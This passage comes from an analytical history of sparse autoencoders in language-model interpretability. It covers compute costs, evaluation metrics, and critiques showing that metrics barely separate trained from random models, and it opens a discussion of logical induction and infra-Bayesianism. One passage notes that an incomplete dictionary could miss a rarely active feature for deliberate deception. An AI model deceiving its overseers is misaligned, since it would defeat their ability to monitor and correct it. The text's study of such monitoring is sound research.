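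| Estimated run | Features | Tokens | Operations to train the SAE | Operations to run the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, illustrative SAE | 2,048 | 10 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Pythia-410M, illustrative SAE | 4,096 | 10 million | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Anthropic's one-layer model, main dictionary | 4,096 | 8 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Anthropic's one-layer model, largest dictionary | 131,072 | 8 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |

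These figures are accurate only to within a small factor, and they assume one pass over the data. A team that reads activations from an early layer can stop running the language model at that layer, which reduces the figures in the last column.

For the small group, running the language model cost more than training the SAE. The group paid for this only once, because it could reuse the saved activations to try different penalty strengths or dictionary sizes. For Anthropic, running the language model was a negligible part of the cost.

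Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU sustains 10¹³ operations per second. Training the small Pythia SAE would take 13 seconds. The team's actual runs took longer, partly because they used more data and partly because moving data takes time. Training Anthropic's largest dictionary would take a little over a week, but training the 4,096-feature dictionary behind most of its analysis would take under six hours, so the factor of 50,000 exaggerates how much computing power the 2023 result required. A small group with a few GPUs could have trained that smaller dictionary, although storing all the activations would have required about 8 terabytes.

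If Anthropic's model had about 13 million parameters in total, as Huben estimates, and was trained on 100 billion tokens, then training it took roughly 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and training the largest dictionary took nearly as many.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's move to a production model in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the layer of neurons they had used before, so the SAEs needed less compute.

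Much of the largest dictionary was wasted. At the end of training, the team counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Going from 4 million to 34 million features made the dictionary eight times larger but produced only about 4.3 times as many live features, roughly 12 million.

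Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet or the cost of the runs. The list of contributions gives some idea of the labour. Engineers built a system to manage interdependent jobs on the company's cluster, spread each SAE over several processors, and wrote code to shuffle a huge store of activations. They also made their displays work for millions of features. The interpretability team had 18 people by then, and scaling SAEs had been one of its main priorities for eight months.

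OpenAI's largest SAE had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. OpenAI hasn't published the width of GPT-4's activation space, so the formula gives only the compute per dimension, which is 12 × 16 million × 40 billion, or about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Each dimension would have taken slightly more compute than Anthropic's entire largest 2023 dictionary. If the width were 10,000, which is only a guess for scale, the total would be about 7.7 × 10²² operations.

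The real total was probably lower, because Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, wrote GPU code that skips most multiplications by zero. In theory, this reduces the computation by up to a factor of six. They estimate that a naive implementation could have been ten times slower at the largest sizes.

OpenAI also had a smaller share of dead features, only 7%, thanks mainly to a better starting point for the encoder and an extra loss term that gives dead features something to learn. The extra term added about 10% to the computation. This left OpenAI with around 15 million live features from a dictionary half the size of Anthropic's. The two companies studied different models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that engineering skill could replace a good deal of computing power.

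Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to train each SAE until it stopped improving, but even they could not do this for the largest one "because of compute constraints".

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers many layers of the open Gemma 2 models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had each concentrated on a single layer of a closed model. Gemma Scope 2 does the same for the later Gemma 3 models.

### The price of a complete dictionary

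Conjecture had warned about the cost in its first report. The team saw no dead features even in their largest dictionaries for the small language model, which might mean the dictionaries were still too small. They took this as "very weak, tentative evidence" that the model had more than 100,000 features, although its residual stream was only 256 numbers wide. If larger models had a similar ratio of features to width, Conjecture wrote, the method might cost more than training the models themselves.

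A short calculation shows when that would happen. If the residual stream has width d, a standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights. An SAE with R features per dimension has 2Rd². Training one SAE for every layer therefore costs, relative to training the model,

```
cost of all SAEs / cost of model  ≈  (R / 6) × (SAE tokens / model tokens)
```

The illustrative SAE for the smaller Pythia model has R = 4 and trains on 10 million tokens, while the model itself trained on 300 billion. Training one such SAE for each layer would take about 1/45,000 of the compute used to train the model, which agrees with the claim by Cunningham and colleagues that SAEs need "orders of magnitude less compute". Conjecture's figure implies an R of about 390. At that size, training the SAEs on 1.5% as many tokens as the model would take as much compute as training the model.

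Both teams were right about the case they had in mind, since a sample of readable features is cheap and a full inventory may not be affordable. But the 390 figure was unreliable. Sharkey later regretted publishing the 100,000 figure because he had the impression that many people read too much into it despite the caveats.

Seventeen months after Conjecture's warning, Anthropic issued a very similar one with much better evidence. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. With the methods available then, finding the rest in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had. They called this untenable and said the field needed significantly more efficient algorithms.

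OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) puts the number of features needed to map a frontier model fully at perhaps billions or trillions. The GPT-4 experiments give a sense of what that means. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. The computation depends on features times tokens, so it grows to the power 1.65. On that basis:

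- twice as many features cost about 3 times as much;
- 1 billion features would cost about 900 times as much as 16 million;
- 1 trillion would cost about 80 million times as much.

The last two figures extrapolate the trend well beyond the data and are probably too low. If the number of training tokens keeps growing more slowly than the number of features, each feature will eventually get almost no training signal, so Gao and colleagues expect the trend to break down. They also found that as language models get larger, SAEs must get larger too to reach the same accuracy.

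A dictionary that covers a small fraction of the features can still be useful, but it can't support the safety argument for which Anthropic first wanted a complete list.

### Who could do which part

The costs led to an apparently unplanned division of labour, in which small groups could show that the effect existed and laboratories could test it on production models.

Training an SAE on a frontier model took access as well as money, because an SAE is trained on activations from inside the model, and customers of Claude or GPT-4 get only the output. A rich outside group could have paid for an SAE with 34 million features but could not have trained it on Claude 3 Sonnet without Anthropic's cooperation. OpenAI released its code, a set of SAEs for the old open model GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing the GPT-4 features, but outsiders still couldn't train SAEs on GPT-4 themselves.

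Open models let outside researchers run small experiments without first training a model, just as the laboratories' own models did for their staff. By the same rule of thumb, training the larger Pythia model took about 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations, some 80,000 times as many as running it on 10 million tokens and training the illustrative SAE combined. Cunningham's team could therefore study a model that they could not easily have afforded to train.

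This only worked because researchers apply an SAE to a finished model. The rival strategy, building language models without superposition, requires training a new language model for each serious trial. An outside group could try that only on very small models, and success there might be weak evidence about large ones. If Anthropic had stuck with this strategy, which it originally preferred, outsiders would have had much less to contribute.

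Google DeepMind later paid to train the SAEs in Gemma Scope and released them for free, so a student can now study features in a fairly capable model without training an SAE. This helps small groups use the method, but it can't explain why the laboratories adopted it, because they had done so before the release.

### Does cheapness explain why laboratories spent so much?

The low cost of trying sparse autoencoders explains who could start, but not why the laboratories went on to spend heavily on scaling them.

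The objection that low cost doesn't explain the adoption of SAEs is mostly right. A laboratory that trains frontier models can afford the computing power for a first trial of almost any interpretability method, so low cost hardly sets SAEs apart. Staff time is scarcer than computing power. Some research, such as a mathematical argument, costs even less than SAEs did because it needs no GPU. If low cost were enough, laboratories would have adopted many theorems.

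Because a first trial cost little, people without a laboratory behind them could produce evidence. Cunningham's results on deeper models were part of Anthropic's case for scaling up. If a first trial had cost as much as the GPT-4 run, there would have been no Conjecture report and no follow-up team. Anthropic might still have tried SAEs, but with less reason to expect them to work.

Templeton and colleagues give a different reason for the heavy spending. After the 2023 paper, a major concern was that the method might not scale to the best models, and so could contribute little to AI safety in practice. Only a large, expensive run could settle the question, and on this account Anthropic paid for one because the answer mattered to its existing plans. This supports the third condition, fit with a research programme, much more than the first.

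The laboratories also didn't have to commit the whole sum at once. Both companies trained many small SAEs first and used the trend to plan the large ones. The conference version of OpenAI's paper, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), gives a formula for the normalized reconstruction error L on GPT-4 activations, where C is the computing power as a fraction of what GPT-4's own training used:

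```
L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)
```

More computing power can reduce only the second term. Ten times as much cuts it by about 18%, and halving it takes roughly 3,800 times as much. These returns are poor but predictable, so a manager could forecast fairly well how much the next increase would reduce the error. The formula doesn't measure whether lower error is worth having, and Gao and colleagues point out that the real goal is the features. Still, a project that can grow in steps, with a forecast at each one, is easier to approve than one that needs its full budget before anyone sees a result. Being able to scale this way helps to explain the later spending, though it depends on having a measure that can be forecast.

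"Heavily" is also relative. The compute axis for that formula is marked from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, so the runs behind the trend were tiny by OpenAI's standards. The 16-million-feature run was bigger, and its team did hit a limit, but the limit was on the interpretability team's share of the computers, which is very different from what the company could afford. Neither Conjecture nor Cunningham's team could have done the same run.

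Recruitment may have been another reason for a large run on a well-known model. Anthropic's paper ends with a recruitment notice for a team that was "growing fast", and a result on Claude surely appealed to more applicants than one on a one-layer model would have. Nothing published shows how much this mattered in the decision, but it would have been a reason to spend more on SAEs even if a cheaper experiment could have answered the scientific question.

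## How could researchers tell that it was working?

OpenAI could forecast how far extra computing power would reduce an SAE's reconstruction error, but an SAE can have a low error and still have the wrong features. Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check an SAE against, so researchers tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. On real models, they measured properties that they hoped would correlate with finding the right features.

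### Artificial data with a known answer

Conjecture scored its artificial-data experiments with the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For each true feature, the team found the most similar direction in the SAE's dictionary, and then averaged these best matches. If the true features g_1 to g_n and the learned directions d_j all have length 1, then

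```
MMCS = (1/n) × [ max_j (g_1 · d_j) + max_j (g_2 · d_j) + ... + max_j (g_n · d_j) ]
```

The formula looks for the best match because an SAE can learn the right features in any order.

Suppose three true features lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and an SAE learns directions at 5°, 100° and 180°.

| True feature | Closest learned direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5° | 0.996 |
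| 120° | 100° | 0.94 |
| 240° | 180° | 0.50 |

The MMCS is 0.81, which sounds good even though the SAE has missed one feature completely. Counting the features whose best match is above a threshold avoids this problem. At a threshold of 0.8, this SAE has recovered two of the three features.

Extra directions never lower the MMCS, because the formula ignores any learned direction that isn't the best match for a true feature. An SAE could therefore learn the same feature ten times without lowering its score, a weakness that Conjecture pointed out. Large dictionaries also score higher by chance. In 100 dimensions, a dictionary of 3,200 random directions would have an MMCS of about 0.35 with any set of true features.

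### Conjecture's substitutes for the right answer

With a real model there are no known features to put into the formula. Conjecture therefore looked for signs that accompanied good recovery on artificial data and that one could also observe without knowing the answer. The team found three candidates:

- **Dead units.** On artificial data there were almost none while the dictionary was no larger than the true number of features. The largest dictionary without dead units was therefore a reasonable guess at the right size.
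- **Flat stretches in the loss.** As the team raised the L1 penalty, the reconstruction loss stayed roughly constant for a while and then jumped. Recovery was good in the flat stretch.
- **Agreement between dictionaries.** The team compared dictionaries of different sizes with each other, using the MMCS. They reasoned that there are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong but only one way to be right, so two dictionaries that agree are probably both right.

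None of the three measures was conclusive on the small language model. No units were dead, no setting was obviously best by its loss, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. The team listed as possible reasons that the dictionaries were too small, that real activations are noisy, and that training had stopped too early. It was also possible that real models have no fixed set of true directions.

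Sharkey later called the language-model results "underwhelming" and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough. He also regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the number of dictionary elements, a problem noticed by Logan Smith of the follow-up team, because it made the right settings harder to find.

At the end of 2022, the method had one clear measure of success, which worked only on artificial data. This may still have mattered a good deal to the method's adoption, because Bricken repeated the artificial-data experiment at Anthropic.

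### Sparsity and accuracy

For SAEs trained on real models, researchers most often report L0 (the average number of features active on a token) and reconstruction error. They often convert the error to "explained variance", which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

Neither L0 nor reconstruction error means much without the other. A dictionary that lists the model's own neurons has no reconstruction error but is no easier to understand than the model. An SAE that uses one feature per token is very sparse but may reconstruct almost nothing. Researchers therefore compare SAEs at the same L0 and prefer the one with the lower error.

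This doesn't tell researchers which L0 to choose. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the L1 penalty, they found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations.

Bricken and colleagues tried to combine the two numbers by looking for the SAE that minimised the total information in the SAE and the data together. But SAEs with hundreds of active features per token could score better on this measure than sparser ones with a higher error. The team dropped the measure because it did not generally match their sense of which features were interpretable.

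Another test is to put the SAE's output back into the language model and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. The usual score compares this damage with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero:

```
loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE output) / (loss with zeros − original loss)
```

The SAE that Anthropic studied most closely recovered 79% of the loss, and its largest SAE recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against taking these percentages at face value because they expected a long tail of rarer features, so each further percentage point would need more features than the last.

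The percentage of loss recovered also depends on how badly the model performs when zeros replace the activations. Cunningham and colleagues instead reported perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. When they replaced one layer's activations in the smaller Pythia model with the SAE's output, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, equivalent to a rise in loss from 3.22 to 3.69. If the loss with zeros were 8 (an invented figure), this SAE would have recovered 90% of the loss, which sounds much better than a 60% rise in perplexity.

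Dead features remained a useful warning sign. Conjecture had treated them as a clue to the right dictionary size, while later teams mostly saw them as wasted capacity. When Cunningham's team applied its method to the neurons inside a layer instead of the residual stream, less than half of a dictionary might be active enough to score. Anthropic's main dictionary of 4,096 features had 168 dead ones and another 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million examples. The team excluded both groups, about 11% of the dictionary, when it measured how interpretable its features were.

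### Scoring a feature's explanation

None of these numbers shows whether a person can understand the features. For this, Cunningham's team used the automated interpretability score that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced in 2023 for neurons. Their version worked as follows:

1. Run the language model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, record how active the feature is on every token, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
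2. Take the 20 fragments on which the feature is most active, show five of them to GPT-4 along with the values, and ask for an explanation of when the feature is active.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the feature's activity on each token of ten new fragments. The feature is highly active in five of these, and the other five are random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual values. This is the feature's score.

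The team skipped features that varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. It used the weaker GPT-3.5 for predictions because the scoring needed the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface did not provide for GPT-4.

A score of 1 means that the explanation predicts the feature's activity perfectly, and 0 means that it is useless. The paper gives the results for the first five features in one dictionary. The dictionary's order is arbitrary, so these five are a fairer sample than hand-picked ones.

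| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The average is about 0.31. At least one explanation is plainly wrong, and the one for the number 5 describes a feature that still seems to respond to several things.

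The comparison with other methods was more encouraging. The team also scored the model's own activation dimensions, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (which finds those along which the data vary most) and independent component analysis, or ICA (which looks for those that are as statistically independent as possible). SAE features scored far higher than all of these in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA features, the best of the alternatives, and in the last layer they scored barely higher than the rest.

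Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, but also that the test may be unfair to features in those layers. People can often explain these features best by their effect on the model's output, which the test did not give to GPT-4.

Half of the test fragments contain unusually strong activity, which makes the feature easier to predict. When the team used only random fragments, scores fell substantially, though SAE features still consistently beat the alternatives, especially in the early layers. With only 640 tokens per feature, a random sample often contains no strong activity, so these lower scores probably understate how well the explanations work.

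### What Anthropic relied on

Bricken and colleagues had "yet to find anything satisfactory" as a single measure, so they used four rough guides. They inspected features by eye, looked at how many features were alive and how often each was active, checked the reconstruction error, and tested the method on artificial data, which they described as crucial to their early progress.

Towards Monosemanticity (2023) treated human judgement as more reliable than any metric. Adam Jermyn, one of its authors, scored how interpretable features and neurons were without knowing which were which. The team's earlier work had concentrated on the texts where a neuron is most active. Many neurons seem to have a single meaning in those texts but respond to unrelated things at lower activity, so Jermyn saw examples from 11 evenly spaced levels of activity and scored each level separately.

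He scored 412 such levels across 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable and 0 meant he couldn't guess what the neuron stood for. The difference is large, but the only annotator co-wrote the paper, and he may have recognised features after spending months looking at them.

The team also ran an automated test with Claude, again using examples from the whole range of activity, and features scored well above neurons. In another test, Claude read the explanation of a feature or neuron and then predicted whether it makes a given token more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

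This last test is especially valuable because the SAE was not trained on the model's output. If an explanation based on what activates a feature also predicts how the feature affects the output, the model probably uses that feature.

### Did numbers or examples persuade people?

Anthropic's paper begins its results with four features, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer data as text). Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked these features because they were easy to analyse. They then turn to the typical feature, and they repeatedly invite readers to browse the features for themselves on an accompanying website.

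For each example, the team also wrote a simple program to recognise the relevant text and compared its results with the feature's activity. The correlation was 0.80 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The base64 program was too broad, since it also picked up hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. When the team removed the Arabic feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained a second model from a different random start, and its SAE contained a nearly identical Arabic feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

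Examples probably did more than summary statistics to persuade people in 2023. An average score of 0.31 would not excite many readers, but a feature for DNA that is not visible in any individual neuron might. The statistics were useful for showing that the good examples were not flukes. Examples also seem to have been more persuasive in 2024, when the Golden Gate Bridge feature became well known without any measure of quality attached to it.

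Once the laboratories had committed to SAEs, measurements became more important, both for OpenAI's forecasts and for researchers at several organisations, who proposed new SAE designs and compared them by reconstruction error at a given L0. Karvonen, Nanda and colleagues later collected the common tests in a public benchmark, SAEBench, which gives people in different organisations a shared way to rank their designs.

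The second of the three conditions, numerical measures of success, therefore explains continued investment better than it explains the first decision to invest. When Anthropic made that decision, it had a clean result on artificial data and some rough indicators.

### Random transformers

An average score can be high even when an SAE hasn't found features the language model learned. Researchers can check for this by running the same test on an untrained model, which has no learned features to find.

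Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. In another they kept the token embeddings and randomised everything else. In a third they used the models' weights saved before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise for every token, so that a repeated word gave it a different input each time.

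They trained SAEs on all of these and sampled 100 features from each SAE. To score a feature, they used a test similar to OpenAI's that takes less compute, in which a language model reads the explanation and judges whether the right tokens are marked in a text. For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On reconstruction measures, the trained and randomised models were also closer to each other than either was to the control.

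This can happen because a random transformer still receives a consistent input for each token, and most words are rare, so its activations have some sparse structure from the start. An SAE can easily find a feature that responds to a single word. The explanation "the word *nature*" will then predict that feature almost perfectly, even though the model has learned nothing about nature. Heap and colleagues show with toy models that random networks can preserve sparse structure in their inputs or even add to it, but they don't claim to have established which happens in transformers.

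They did find that trained and randomised models differed in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In randomised models the features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had already run a similar check in 2023. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. This SAE learned many features for single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the others. By contrast, one of their SAEs for the trained model had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

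The two results are compatible. Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for the randomised versions of their smallest models, and the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew. So the score was probably more informative for the small models on which outsiders and Anthropic first tried SAEs than for the larger ones the laboratories later spent money on.

Heap and colleagues first concluded, in a version of the paper titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, that features from random and trained models were "approximately equally interpretable". In the later version, they limit the claim to "many settings" and to the common metrics, and accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learning.

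### Dictionaries that could not learn

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published in 2026, reverses the experiment by keeping the trained language model and crippling the SAE. Its main tests use the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with dictionaries of 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of training text. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted kinds:

- a frozen decoder, whose feature directions stay at their random starting values;
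- a frozen encoder, in which the weights that decide when a feature is active stay random, though its threshold can still change;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move, but only as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

They compared these on measures from SAEBench and related work. "Sparse probing" picks the one feature that best predicts a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures its accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. "Causal editing" tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages success at changing the target and success at preserving the rest.

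| SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 (about 160 active features) | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. *Sanity Checks* concludes that the restricted SAEs match the fully trained ones and that current measures aren't enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

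The second conclusion is well supported, but "match" is too strong. The paper's headline figures use whichever restricted SAE did best on each measure, and no single restricted SAE comes close to the fully trained ones on every measure. The one with a frozen decoder comes close on sparse probing but does much worse on causal editing. In the paper's tests, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each kind of SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of no difference.

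The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.02, so each feature can move a long way towards something meaningful without breaking the rule. *Sanity Checks* calculates that a true feature has practically no chance of lying inside the permitted region, but this rules out only a close match, and a partial match might be enough to do well on these tests.

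A high interpretability score is less surprising when only the decoder is restricted, because the score depends on when a feature is active, and the encoder that determines this was still trained. Freezing the encoder is the harder test, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 with a frozen encoder.

The causal editing test could hardly distinguish a good SAE from a broken one on one layer of Llama 3, a model from Meta. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to change the target but preserves everything else. A restricted SAE on that layer had an explained variance of zero and chance-level probing, yet it scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAEs scored about 0.53. The similar scores there are therefore weak evidence about whether SAEs learn.

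Sparse probing is the least informative test because, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will predict a given concept by luck, so even a random dictionary scores fairly well.

The paper also reports a training result that makes reconstruction look like an unreliable measure. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, even though most of its feature directions were still near their random starting values.

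### Harder artificial data

*Sanity Checks* also ran the test in which three of four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the true features. The test resembled Conjecture's experiment, but Conjecture used two features per dimension and this test used 32 (3,200 features in 100 dimensions), which is closer to the dictionary sizes researchers use in practice. About 20 features were active at a time, and the SAEs had the correct dictionary size and L0.

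The fourth design, TopK, did considerably better. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the most active features on each token and sets the rest to zero. OpenAI used this design to study GPT-4. TopK found 43% of the true features when some were much more common than others, and 99.9% when all were equally common. With equally common features, a related design called BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens at once, recovered 3 of 3,200 features while explaining about 67% of the variance.

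A short calculation shows how an SAE can miss nearly all the features and still explain most of the variance. In the unequal case, each feature's probability of being active was drawn at random from a range between about 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The range covers 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common fraction q of the features accounts for roughly this share of all activity:

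```
share of activity ≈ 1 − 10^(−4.3 q)

q = 0.09:   1 − 10^(−0.39)  ≈  0.59
q = 0.43:   1 − 10^(−1.85)  ≈  0.99
```

The SAEs found almost exactly the most common 9% of features, which account for 59% of the activity. Learning the others would do little to reduce the reconstruction loss. More worryingly, all four designs had the same explained variance of 0.71, including TopK, whose recovered features cover about 99% of the activity. Someone who looked only at explained variance would have had no reason to prefer TopK.

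These features activated independently of one another, which is unrealistic. SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses artificial data with more structured correlations. *Sanity Checks* reports results on this benchmark for the same four designs at two sparsity levels. JumpReLU learns an activity threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka arranges its features in a hierarchy.

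| Design | Active features | Explained variance | MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK's advantage does not carry over to real activations, at least on the tests with restricted SAEs. On Gemma 2, the restricted versions of TopK stayed competitive with the fully trained one, as they did for the other designs. *Sanity Checks* therefore attributes TopK's success on artificial data to the simplified setting. It presents its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

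### Ranking SAEs and trusting one

*Sanity Checks* uses the SynthSAEBench results to show that SAEs can explain much of the variance yet recover features poorly. BatchTopK, for example, explains 89% of the variance but has an MMCS of only 0.49. In the same table, however, ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gives almost the same order as ranking them by MMCS, with a rank correlation of about 0.98. Only two SAEs swap places, and they are nearly tied on both measures.

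A team that wants to improve its SAEs mostly needs to rank them correctly. If lower error reliably means a better SAE, the team can make progress without knowing how good any version is. Eight SAEs on one benchmark are not much evidence that this holds in general, and the four-way tie at 0.71 is a counterexample. Still, these results show how a research programme could make real improvements by reducing error, even though error is weak evidence of whether the features are right.

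Ranking also gave the laboratories most of what they needed to decide whether to continue. A manager could see the error fall, researchers at different companies could compare designs, and a newcomer could tell within days whether an idea helped. The hypothesis about uptake is therefore compatible with the evidence that the measures were poor guides to the truth. The measures also could not show whether SAEs would beat simpler methods at practical jobs.

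Anthropic's original safety argument depends on a complete list of features, so a ranking is not nearly enough to support it. A feature for deliberate deception might be active very rarely in ordinary text. Missing a feature that is active on one token in a million barely affects an SAE's reconstruction error, loss recovered or average interpretability, so all three can keep improving while the feature stays missing.

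## Why did more conceptual alignment ideas not reach the laboratories?

Researchers working on SAEs could measure progress by the fall in reconstruction error long before anyone knew whether the features were right. Conceptual alignment research rarely has a comparable measure. It seeks definitions, theorems or arguments about how advanced AI will behave, mostly without experiments on current models, and much of it comes from small groups. If the three conditions explain why laboratories took up SAEs, they should also help explain why this work mostly stayed with the people who started it.

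A theorem may cost no more than a researcher's salary, but a laboratory wants to know whether it can learn anything about its own models from the theorem. The cost that matters is therefore the cost of the cheapest experiment that would answer this. The central ideas of the four programmes below are precise enough for us to ask what that experiment would be, what number would show progress, and which team could have used the answer.

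### Logical induction

Someone who knows exactly which calculation a computer is running can still be unsure of the result, because they haven't worked it out. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A true mathematical statement follows logically from any other statement, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

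*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposes a weaker standard for reasoners with limited time. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if, roughly, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

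Suppose the reasoner always prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader can sell one share, wait until somebody has computed the digit, and then sell the next. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader receives 50 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. The trader's profits grow without limit, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor. A logical inductor's price has to settle near 10 cents.

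The MIRI team found an algorithm that meets the standard and proved that many other desirable properties follow from it. But they called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because the algorithm wastes computing power and its guarantees hold only in the limit or after a very long time.

It is hard to think of an experiment that would have persuaded a laboratory to take up logical induction. A team could ask a language model for probabilities on arithmetic statements and check whether the statements it rates at 30% are true 30% of the time. This test is easy to run and gives a numerical result, but it doesn't require logical induction. Kadavath and colleagues had found by 2022 that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) notes. No finite set of tests could show that a model violates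 the logical induction criterion, because a logical inductor remains one even if its probabilities are changed on finitely many days.

Theorists do value the result. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy published a research agenda on the learning theory of alignment in 2018, and in 2020 she and Alexander Appel began publishing a theory called infra-Bayesianism. The theory addresses a problem in the usual Bayesian account of learning, in which a learner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts its belief towards the true one. The world is far more complicated than any learner inside it, so the true hypothesis is usually not on the list, and many of the guarantees that rely on it being there no longer apply.

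An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. It is a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case:

```
choose the policy that maximises   min over μ in C of  E_μ[reward]
```

Suppose one option succeeds 50% of the time, and the agent knows only that another succeeds between 40% and 90% of the time. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over that range expects the second option to succeed 65% of the time and takes it. An infra-Bayesian agent that must choose once compares the worst cases, 50% and 40%, and takes the first option.

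*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) is mainly about regret, which in this setting is roughly how far an agent's reward falls short of what a correct hypothesis guarantees. The paper includes a class of hypotheses that make only weak predictions. Each has one recommended action for each state and predicts only that, if the agent takes that action, the reward plus a score for the next state will average at least some constant.

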